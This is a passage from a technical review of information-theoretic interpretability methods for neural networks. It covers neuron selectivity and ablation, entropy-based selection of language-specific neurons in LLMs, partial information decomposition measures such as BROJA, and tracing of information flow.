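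Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images increased. In convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, meaning all the neurons that apply the same weights at different positions of an image. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095 in a fully connected MNIST network and −0.428 in a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They repeated the tests with mutual information in place of the selectivity index, and it was also generally a poor predictor of damage.

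Amjad and colleagues argue that Simpson's paradox reconciles the two sets of results. It can't explain all of them, because Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately. In the CIFAR-10 network, they still found that removing more selective units did less damage in the early layers, and that selectivity was unrelated to damage in the later ones. Two differences between the experiments may explain the rest. Morcos and colleagues removed single units, and their convolutional networks used batch normalization, which also eliminated the link with damage in Amjad and colleagues' own tests.

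The practical lesson for shrinking a network is to compare neurons only within a layer. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in language models, although it scores neurons by how consistently they contribute to their layer's output and not by information. The meaning of a high score also depends on which variables are measured. *MI-PRUN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the mutual information between the input and the output of a whole block of a language model. It removes the blocks with the highest values, on the grounds that such a block mostly passes on what it receives.

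### Where layer-by-layer ranking fails

In sigmoid networks, the scores were barely related to importance, even within a layer. With batch normalization, the results were inconclusive for both activation functions. The batch-normalized networks had more neurons that were active and individually informative, yet removing the highest-ranked ones had little effect. Amjad and colleagues suggest that batch normalization combined with dropout increases redundancy, which would protect the network no matter which neurons it loses.

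Redundancy also weakens the scores in networks without batch normalization. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 250 top-ranked neurons had to be removed before classification failed, although 100 of them were enough for full accuracy. Neurons in the first hidden layer had high entropy but little mutual information, and ranking them was hardly better than choosing at random. Amjad and colleagues suspect that these neurons are informative only in combination. Scores for single neurons cannot detect either redundancy or information that neurons carry only in combination.

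The choice of damage measure also matters, because an informative neuron can be important for one class and look unimportant in an average over all classes. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolei Zhou and others on AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each class, Zhou's group removed the ten most informative units from the fifth convolutional layer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but detection of that class fell by more than 40% on average.

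Removing neurons from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons during training. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this objection and tests the need for selectivity by adding a term to the training objective that controls how selective neurons become. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), follow-up work found that networks trained to be less selective coped better with naturally corrupted images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that the same follow-up work also found that more selectivity protected networks against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to fool the network. Selectivity therefore affects how a network behaves, even where it is a poor guide to which neurons can be removed.

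### Scoring neurons for concepts

In *Opening the black box of neural nets*, Roxlo and Reece (2018) applied such scores to concepts instead of classes. They trained networks to separate simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical particle from ordinary background collisions, and measured the mutual information between each hidden neuron and variables that physicists had designed for the same task. Dividing by $\sqrt{H(T)H(Y)}$ put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Some neurons had high scores for one of these variables, yet the network appeared to have learned a simpler pattern than the variable. A high score therefore showed that the neuron and the variable were statistically dependent, but was not evidence that the network computed the physicists' formula.

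Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for neurons that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. The tables described patients in an emergency department, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. Their scores start from mutual information but use only its rank. The surprisal of neuron $i$ for concept $j$ is

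$$s_{ij} = -\ln\left(\text{share of neurons with at least as much information about } j \text{ as neuron } i\right)$$

and the neuron's selectivity for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts:

$$\text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_c s_{ic}}$$

TabPFN has 2,304 neurons, in 12 layers of 192, so the highest possible surprisal is $\ln 2304 = 7.74$. Most neurons were neither salient nor selective. The best result was for predicting transfer to intensive care, where one neuron in the last layer ranked fifth for congenital malformations, with a surprisal of 6.13 and a selectivity of 0.73. For predicting hospitalization, a neuron in the eighth layer had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. Both results were statistically significant after correction for the number of neuron–concept pairs. The best results for the other two tasks, predicting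 death in hospital and critical outcomes, were not significant.

Because these scores use ranks, a neuron could rank first for a concept while carrying very little information about it, if the others carried even less. The ranking also pools all 12 layers, and Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their significance tests don't account for differences between layers.

### Selecting language-specific neurons by entropy

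In language models, researchers have used an entropy score to find neurons that are specific to one human language. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer includes a feed-forward block with neurons much like those in an image classifier. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, fed models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of up to seven languages. For each neuron they measured $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation is above zero. They then scaled these shares to add up to 1 and took the entropy, which they call language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

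$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

A low LAPE marks a neuron as specific, whereas a low entropy in Amjad and colleagues' experiment marked a neuron as uninformative, because the two entropies describe different variables. Amjad and colleagues' entropy is the uncertainty about the neuron's state. If all languages are equally common, LAPE is the uncertainty about the text's language that remains after the neuron fires. With seven languages and base-2 logarithms, that uncertainty is 2.81 bits before the neuron fires. It falls to 1 bit if the neuron fires equally often on French and Spanish and never on other languages, and to zero if it fires only on French.

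LAPE does not account for how often a neuron fires. A neuron that fires on one French token in a thousand, and never in another language, gets a perfect score of zero but carries only about 0.0004 bits of mutual information with the language. So when Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, they also require a high firing rate in at least one language. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the required rate was 51.5% of tokens. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on such thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages can still count as specific to each of them.

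The method selected about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one language at a time and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Language of the questions | All neurons kept | Random neurons removed | That language's neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
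| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

Here, unlike in Morcos and colleagues' networks, a single-neuron score did identify neurons whose removal matters. But the effects were not fully specific to each language. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade to 2.57, almost as much as removing the French neurons did. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

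The selected neurons were mostly near the two ends of the network. The second layer had about 7,000, each of the last four had more than 1,000, and layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. Tang and colleagues infer that the outer layers translate between individual languages and a shared internal representation. But LAPE ranks all layers together, so a low count in the middle layers does not mean they are unimportant for handling languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move the model's internal state between language-specific and shared representations. Many of them are not specific to any language, so earlier selection methods missed them.

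### What later tests found

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) repeated the removal test on two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. Setting the neurons selected for a language to zero made the models worse at predicting text in that language. But on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese and from 75.0% to 74.4% in Hindi. Mondal and colleagues conclude that worse text prediction does not lead directly to worse task performance.

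Their results on a question-answering task fit that conclusion poorly. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. Question answering requires the model to produce words in the language, while the sentence task only requires it to choose between three labels, so the selected neurons may matter more for writing a language than for understanding it. Still, the models did not consistently improve when Mondal and colleagues set these neurons to activations typical of the target language, and fine-tuning the selected neurons worked no better than fine-tuning random ones.

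Mondal and colleagues also point out that LAPE depends on which languages are in the sample. A neuron that fires on both Hindi and Marathi looks specific to Hindi if the sample contains no Marathi. The selected neurons can also be specific to a language's alphabet rather than to the language itself. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted Hindi and other languages into Latin letters without changing the words, then ran the selection again. The neurons selected for the converted text overlapped little with those for the original, and almost not at all with those for English. Shuffling the word order changed the selection much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap before and after shuffling was often above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

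A neuron that LAPE labels "Hindi" may mostly respond to Devanagari letters. When Verma and colleagues intervened on the models, text generation depended most on units that stayed the same under such changes of surface form. Low entropy shows that a neuron fires mostly on one part of the sample, but not which property of that part is responsible.

Counting only activations above zero is also a problem because many recent models use SiLU, a smooth function that gives small negative outputs where ReLU would give zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the full range of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages. It selects a neuron for a language if the neuron's activations in that language overlap very little with those in all the others. To test the selected neurons, the study replaces their activations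 with the mean from the other languages and measures how much worse the model predicts text.

In Llama 3.1, changing the neurons selected by the overlap method did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron on Wikipedia text as changing those selected by LAPE, averaged over seven languages. Changing the 1,983 neurons that only the overlap method selected did nearly three times as much damage as changing the 3,598 that only LAPE selected. The size of the change was unlikely to be responsible, since changing random neurons by a matching amount had only about 1% of the effect.

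The difference was largest for English. Removing the 61 English neurons that LAPE selected did no measurable damage to the model's English. Changing their activations switched the model's output from another language into English 97% of the time, so these neurons could produce English output even though the model did not need them for it. Using the same neurons to switch the output out of English worked only 1% of the time. Neurons with negative average activations on English text, which LAPE cannot detect, worked 75% of the time.

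Counting positive activations works even worse closer to the output of the feed-forward block. In these models, a second signal multiplies each activation before it reaches the rest of the network. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so LAPE gives nearly every neuron a similar score. When the researchers selected neurons from these products, the ability to damage one language while sparing the others fell by 74–90% for LAPE and a close variant, compared with 29–37% for the overlap method.

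## Information that neurons share and information they carry only together

Single-neuron scores miss information that neurons carry only in combination. The earlier example of two neurons that reveal the class only together is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The table shows this function for two neurons that fire independently, each on half of all pictures.

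| First neuron | Second neuron | Share of pictures | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | 25% | dog |
| silent | fires | 25% | cat |
| fires | silent | 25% | cat |
| fires | fires | 25% | dog |

The network predicts "cat" half the time whether or not one of the two neurons fires, so each neuron alone carries 0 bits about the predicted class, while the two together carry 1 bit.

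Two neurons can also carry less information together than the sum of their single scores. If two identical neurons fire on exactly the pictures that the network labels "cat", each carries 1 bit about the predicted class, but the pair also carries only 1 bit because the second neuron repeats the first. Adding the single scores therefore gives too low a total for the exclusive-or pair (0 bits) and too high a total for the identical pair (2 bits).

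No way of combining the neurons' individual scores can give the total information they carry, because the same scores can fit different totals. Two neurons unrelated to the prediction both score 0, as the exclusive-or pair does, but they carry no information together. Two neurons that each score 1 may be copies of each other, with a total of 1 bit, or they may carry different bits about a choice among four classes, with a total of 2. A list of individual scores therefore can't explain a prediction that depends on combinations of neurons.

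The scores also do not predict how removing a neuron affects the prediction. Setting one of the exclusive-or neurons to zero changes the prediction on half of the pictures, although that neuron's score is 0. Suppose the next layer predicts "cat" when at least one of the identical neurons fires. Setting one of them to zero then changes no predictions, although its score is 1 bit. A smallest informative set could include either of the identical neurons to represent the pair, so there may be more than one such set.

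### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

An older measure, interaction information, compares what a neuron adds once another is known with what it carries alone:

$$I(T_1;Y \mid T_2) - I(T_1;Y)$$

Interaction information is +1 bit for the exclusive-or pair and −1 bit for the identical pair. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) shows that it equals synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel, as in an example where half a bit of each gives zero. With three neurons, the sign no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy. Interaction information is +1 bit both when all three are copies of the output and when the output depends on whether an odd number of them fire.

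Williams and Beer therefore proposed partial information decomposition, which measures redundancy and synergy separately. It splits the information that two neurons carry about an output into four parts. The redundant part $R$ is available from either neuron, the unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ are each available from only one, and the synergistic part $S$ is available only from both together. Three equations link these parts to mutual information:

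$$I(T_1;Y) = R + U_1$$

$$I(T_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

$$I(T_1,T_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

It follows that $I(T_1;Y \mid T_2) = U_1 + S$. Conditional mutual information combines the information that only the first neuron carries with the information that the two neurons carry only together.

Three equations are not enough to determine four unknowns in general. If no part can be negative, they do determine the parts in the two extreme cases, giving the exclusive-or pair 1 bit of synergy and the identical pair 1 bit of redundancy. For most pairs, they give only a range. The two cat-and-dog neurons described earlier, whose mistakes are unrelated within each class, carry 0.278 bits each about the true label and 0.460 bits together. Their redundancy could be anything from 0.096 to 0.278 bits, with the synergy always 0.096 bits less. More data would not narrow the range, since every value in it fits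 the same probabilities. A researcher has to choose a definition of one part, usually redundancy, and then calculate the other three from the equations.

### Two definitions and the objections to them

Williams and Beer's own definition starts from the information that a neuron provides about one value of the output:

$$I(Y{=}y;T) = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid t)}{p(y)}$$

For each value, they take the smaller of the two neurons' amounts, and then average over the values:

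$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;T_i)$$

The main objection to $I_{\min}$ is that it compares how much information the neurons provide and ignores whether it is the same information. Suppose two neurons together identify one of four equally common classes. The first separates classes 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the second separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Each provides 1 bit about every class, so $I_{\min}$ assigns the pair 1 bit of redundancy, even though the neurons are independent of each other. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes how this case led other researchers to look for alternatives.

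One of the best-known alternatives is BROJA, which takes its name from the initials of its inventors. It defines the unique part first:

$$U_1 = \min_{Q} I_Q(T_1;Y \mid T_2)$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all joint distributions in which each neuron keeps its own relationship with the output, while the relationship between the neurons may change. The first neuron's unique information is what it adds to the second neuron's information about the output, in the distribution where it adds the least. This definition is motivated by an idea from decision theory, that a neuron has unique information if, for some decision whose reward depends on the output, knowing its activation gives a higher expected reward than knowing the other's.

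The table applies both definitions to five pairs of neurons, with all values in bits. In each row, the unique part is the same for both neurons. In the fourth row, cats, dogs and birds are equally common, and one neuron fires only on dogs while the other fires only on birds.

| Pair of neurons | Total | $I_{\min}$: redundant / unique to each / synergistic | BROJA: redundant / unique to each / synergistic |
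|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Independent, four classes | 2 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Dog detector and bird detector | 1.585 | 0.585 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.252 / 0.667 / 0 |
| Cat-and-dog neurons with unrelated mistakes | 0.460 | 0.278 / 0 / 0.182 | 0.278 / 0 / 0.182 |

The dog and bird detectors come from an example by Williams and Beer. They argue that the synergy is real, because only the two neurons together reveal whether the picture shows a cat. Under BROJA there is no synergy, so a claim that two neurons "work synergistically" can depend entirely on the definition of synergy.

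Critics often object that BROJA can inflate the correlation between the sources, as in the last row. The two neurons make unrelated mistakes, but because they have the same firing rates, they always fire together in one of the permitted distributions $Q$. Neither adds anything to the other there, so BROJA finds no unique information in either. Critics also consider its decision-theoretic basis too narrow. Its most practical limitation is that it gives a full decomposition only for two sources. Even so, BROJA satisfies 16 of the mathematical properties in Liardi and colleagues' comparison, more than any other measure.

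Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 measures and report no consensus on which is best. These measures can give very different results. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) applies three measures to the same two sources and gets redundancies of 0.21, 0.42 and 0 bits.

No future measure can have all the properties that researchers would like. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that three familiar features of Shannon's theory cannot all carry over to the decomposition:

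- No part is negative.
- The parts stay the same when the values of a variable get new names.
- The parts obey a chain rule, so that information about two outputs equals the information about the first plus the information about the second once the first is known.

### More than two neurons

With three neurons, some parts mix redundancy and synergy, such as the information available either from the first neuron alone or from the second and third together. The number of parts grows much faster than the number of equations. Two neurons have 4 parts and 3 equations, three have 18 and 7, four have 166 and 15, and five have 7,579 and 31. Williams and Beer put the number of parts for eight neurons at more than $5 \times 10^{22}$. Even a small image classifier may have 100 neurons in a layer.

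*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) raises a problem of principle, arguing that the parts of a decomposition need not add up to the whole. Suppose that two neurons fire independently, each half of the time, that a third fires exactly when only one of them fires, and that the output is the full pattern of all three. The total information is 2 bits, because any two of the neurons determine the third. But each neuron's bit is available either from that neuron or from the other two together, which gives three parts of 1 bit each, or 3 bits in all.

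The argument rests on the assumption that independent neurons have no redundant information about an output that copies them, a property that $I_{\min}$ lacks. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition can satisfy a version of this property and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every part nonnegative. Some later measures allow negative parts, which are interpreted as misinformation, much like negative values of pointwise mutual information.

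In practice, researchers avoid the full decomposition. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, consider it intractable for six or more sources. They list shortcuts such as computing only the parts of interest, decomposing small subsets and combining the results, or summarizing the balance between synergy and redundancy in a single number.

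### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, decomposed information for pairs of components in language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. In most of the models the components were attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they were experts, alternative feed-forward blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token. The method, borrowed from research on the human brain, has four steps:

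1. The model writes a 100-token answer to each of 60 prompts, which range from grammar correction to creative writing. At every token, the researchers record the length of each head's output vector, so each answer gives a series of 100 numbers per head.
2. For every pair of heads, they decompose the information that the two current values carry about the two values at the next token.
3. They keep two of the 16 resulting parts. One is information that is synergistic at the current token and remains so at the next, and the other is information that is redundant at both.
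4. They average each part over all pairs that include a given head, rank the heads on both averages, and subtract one rank from the other.

The quantity that they decompose is

$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t\,;\,X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

where $X^1_t$ and $X^2_t$ are the lengths of the two heads' output vectors at token $t$.

Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads near the input and output ranked as the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints from different stages of training, this pattern was absent at the start and developed gradually.

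Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the ranking predicts the effect of interventions. In four models, they switched off heads or experts one after another and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the intact model's. Switching off the most synergistic components first changed the probabilities more than switching off components in random order, which they repeated five times.

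In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads or experts and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter, less when it was in a random quarter, and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

They also trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half (Hedges' $g$ of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the runs, so a high value can reflect consistent runs as well as a large gain. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference to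 accuracy.

These results show that the ranking picks out components that matter, but not that synergy is why they matter. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole model. The extra damage could therefore come from the heads' position, just as depth distorted the rankings of single neurons across a whole network. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

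The synergy here is information that two heads' activity carries about the same two heads' activity one token later, not information about an answer. Two heads could rank as highly synergistic even if the rest of the model used neither head's output. Only the interventions link the ranking to the model's output, and they show an average effect over many tokens or problems and do not explain any single prediction. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task, and the ranking does not measure any such outcome.

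Other simplifications also affect the ranking. A vector's length does not show its direction, so a head that writes opposite messages with equal strength appears unchanged. Riedl and Rosas note that the analysis covers only pairs, so it would miss information that three or more heads carry jointly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they used $I_{\min}$, while Riedl and Rosas describe the measure as the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations. Both definitions compare only amounts of information, so the objection about independent neurons applies to both.

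### Decompositions that include the answer

Other studies decompose information about an answer using sources other than neurons. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) examined 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The two sources are the image and text embeddings, the vectors that represent the image and text inside the model. The output is the model's own prediction, so the calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers. To find out what the model would predict from the text alone, Xiu and colleagues replace the image embeddings with noise of the same mean and spread. They replace the text embeddings in the same way to find out what it would predict from the image alone.

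Measured with BROJA, synergy was high on two of four benchmarks, including a test of general visual reasoning. On the other two, one of which covers medical images, synergy was lower and the text contributed more unique information. These results indicate whether a model tends to combine image and text on a given benchmark, but they do not identify the neurons that combine them or explain the answer to a particular question.

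*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies BROJA to the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. One source is the current reasoning step, the other is all the preceding text, and the output variable is the final answer. If a problem asks for $3x + 2y$, and one step computes $3x$ and the next computes $2y$, the information in these two steps is mostly synergistic. When Halder and colleagues added random errors to one of the two steps, the synergy fell and the correct step's unique information rose.

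The decomposition needs probabilities, which a single piece of reasoning doesn't provide, so GPT-4o-mini rewrites the problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers but the same steps. A small language model turns each step, the text before it and the answer into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts each of the three kinds of vector into 10 groups. The frequencies of these groups give the probabilities. A step counts as repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier text exceeds 1.25 times the larger of its unique and synergistic information.

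On a data set in which annotators had marked redundant steps, the method classified 61.91% of steps correctly, compared with 51.60% for a measure of text similarity and 48.38% for a measure of each step's information gain. In three models' solutions to school mathematics problems, the number of repetitive steps rose with the length of the reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.73. This is partly because longer solutions have more steps that could be counted as repetitive.

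Fine-tuning a model on solutions with fewer repetitive steps made its answers shorter without much loss of accuracy. Such solutions also tend to be shorter, so their length alone might have had a similar effect.

The small samples are another weakness. Dividing each of three variables into ten groups gives 1,000 possible combinations, but there are at most about 50 examples. Many pairs of groups for the current step and the earlier text will occur only once, which can exaggerate the information that the step and the text carry together, just as unique activation patterns did for labels.

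Even with unlimited samples, the method would describe relationships between texts, most of which GPT-4o-mini wrote. It can show that a step repeats information about the answer that was already in the text, but not whether the original model used that step to reach its answer, because it does not examine the model's activations or remove the step to see what changes.

### Redundancy among triples of attention heads

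*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) looks for interactions among attention heads within a layer of BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. For each of 500 mathematics problems, it represents each head's activity by the positions of the tokens the head attends to most. It then computes the interaction information of three heads, treating the third as the output. Every triple had a negative value, such as −5.403 for the first three heads of GPT-2, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among the heads.

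The negative values may instead come from the small number of problems, which limits the entropy estimates just as the number of images limited the binned estimates. With 500 problems, the limit is $\ln 500$, or 6.215 nats. Two heads that each produce a different pattern for every problem appear to share all 6.215 nats, even if they are unrelated. The study reports this value for almost every pair of heads in BERT's first layer.

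Three such heads would have an interaction information of −6.215 nats. If one head has lower entropy, the interaction information is the negative of that head's entropy, which fits the GPT-2 triple. Shuffling one head's patterns among the problems would not change any of these values, so they are not evidence that the heads do similar work.

Bouchaffra also removed heads from GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in each layer raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. Random removal sometimes did better when less than about 12% of the heads were removed.

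This test does not support the claim about triples, because the pruning score does not use them. The score adds a head's entropy to half of its mutual information with each other head in its layer. If the estimates have reached the 500-problem limit, that mutual information depends only on the entropies of single heads, so the method amounts to removing the heads with the lowest entropy. The score also includes no output variable, so even an accurate estimate would not measure what the heads jointly contribute to a prediction.

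## Tracing information about the answer through connections, modules and tokens

A decomposition describes how components share information, but not how that information reaches the output. Several researchers have tried to trace its route along the connections between neurons, through groups of neurons in a layer, or through the words a language model writes before it answers. If the tracing works, it should distinguish neurons that pass information on from neurons that only hold it.

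### Multiplying information along paths

Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, treat a trained network as a graph with neurons as its nodes. Their method, Neural Information Flow, scores each input feature for each class in three steps:

1. Estimate the information on every connection, or link.
2. Multiply the estimates along each path from the feature to the class's output neuron.
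3. Add up the products over all such paths.

For a link from feature $X_i$ to a neuron $Q$, the estimate is

$$F = I(X;Q) - \beta \sum_{j<i} I(X_i;X_j)$$

The first term is the information that the input $X$ carries about $Q$. The second penalizes information that the feature shares with features earlier in the list, so it depends on the list's order. Davis and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0005. As written, the formula hardly distinguishes between features, because the first term is the same for all of them and the penalty is tiny.

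The multiplication would be wrong even if the information for each feature and link were exact. Davis and colleagues assume that mutual information is "composable", which a network with two hidden neurons disproves. Let the features $A$ and $B$ be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. One hidden neuron computes $2A + B$ and the other copies $A$. The output neuron subtracts twice the second neuron's activation from the first's, which leaves exactly $B$.

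| Path | First link | Second link | Product | What the feature really carries about the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, neuron $2A+B$, output | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0 bits |
| $A$, neuron $A$, output | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| $B$, neuron $2A+B$, output | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |

Both features get a total score of 1, although the output does not depend on $A$. The neuron $2A+B$ carries one bit about $A$ and one bit about the output, but they are different bits. Multiplication also gets the amounts wrong. If two links in a row each pass on a choice among four equally common classes, each link carries 2 bits and so does the whole path. The product is 4, which violates the data processing inequality because a path cannot carry more information than any of its links.

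In small networks trained on measurements of irises and banknotes, Davis and colleagues set low-scoring weights to zero and lost little accuracy. This result does not support the method, because they describe these as the weights of neurons with zero activation, and removing such neurons cannot change a prediction.

Davis and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the method's scores with the raw mutual information between inputs and classes. The test statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means that the distributions are identical and 1 means that they do not overlap. The statistic was 1.0 (p = 0.011) for Neural Information Flow, 0.75 (p = 0.107) for SHAP and 0.25 (p = 0.996) for Integrated Gradients; the last two are established methods of scoring input features. Neural Information Flow therefore fits worst of the three, and its result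 is the only one that rejects a common distribution at the 5% level, although Davis and colleagues conclude that its scores probably come from the same distribution as the raw mutual information. All three p-values match what a standard approximation gives for samples of four values each, so the test is weak evidence either way.

### Which connections carry the message

In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) take a sounder approach. They start by defining what it means for a connection to carry information about a variable of interest, which they call the message. They require that if no connection carries information about the message at one step, no connection can carry any later.

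Defining a connection as carrying information when its signal has positive mutual information with the message fails this requirement, because the exclusive-or is a counterexample. Suppose one connection transmits $M \oplus Z$, where $M$ is a one-bit message, $Z$ is an unrelated random bit and $\oplus$ is the exclusive-or, and another transmits $Z$. As with the earlier exclusive-or pair, only a neuron that receives both signals can recover $M$. The table shows how much a connection reveals about $M$ once some of the other signals are known. Within a row, the values are the same for every connection.

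| Signals on the connections | No other signal known | Best single other signal known | All other signals known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M \oplus Z$, $Z$ | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $M \oplus Z_1 \oplus Z_2$, $Z_1$, $Z_2$ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $M \oplus Z$ twice, $Z$ twice | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The signals in each row together determine $M$, yet every column has a zero. Conditioning on a single other signal fails when two random bits hide the message. Conditioning on all the others fails when there are duplicates, since a copy adds nothing to what is already known. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore define a connection $E$ as carrying information about $M$ if some set $S$ of the other connections at the same step satisfies

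$$I(M; X_E \mid X_S) > 0$$

where $X_E$ is the signal on $E$ and $X_S$ the signals on the set. With this definition, they prove that an unbroken path of information leads from the input to any output that depends on the message. The price is that the connection transmitting $Z$ also counts, although $Z$ is a random number with no relation to the message until something combines it with $M \oplus Z$. The definition is also expensive to check. With 20 connections, there are 524,288 possible sets for each one.

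### Whether flow predicts the effect of an edit

This definition uses only observed signals, so it does not guarantee that a connection with information flow affects the output. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether it does in trained networks. All outgoing connections of a neuron transmit the same activation with different weights, so they measured the flow for each neuron $V$ and then scaled it by the weight $w_E$ of each outgoing connection:

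$$F_M(V) = \max_S I(M; T_V \mid T_S), \qquad F_M(E) = |w_E|\,F_M(V)$$

Here $T_V$ is the neuron's activation and $T_S$ stands for the activations of a set of neurons in the same layer.

In most of the tests, a classifier was trained to predict the message from the activations, and its accuracy gave a lower bound on the information. The estimate of conditional information is the difference between two such bounds, so it is not itself a bound.

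They traced two messages through each network. One was the true label, and the other was a protected attribute, such as sex, that should not influence the prediction. The networks were small, and there were 100 of them for each of four cases:

- Artificial data with three features, two of them biased by the attribute, and a network with one hidden layer of three neurons.
- Records of 10,600 people from the 1994 US census, with high or low income as the label and sex as the attribute, and a network of the same size.
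- The same records with two more features, and a network with two hidden layers of three neurons.
- MNIST digits, with 4 and 9 as one class, 5 and 8 as the other, and odd or even as the attribute. This network had five hidden layers of six neurons.

Venkatesh and colleagues removed one connection at a time and measured the change in accuracy and in bias, which is how much the predicted class reveals about the attribute. A negative correlation in the table means that removing connections with more flow caused larger drops.

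| Case | Label flow and change in accuracy, by layer | Attribute flow and change in bias, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census, smaller network | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census, larger network | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

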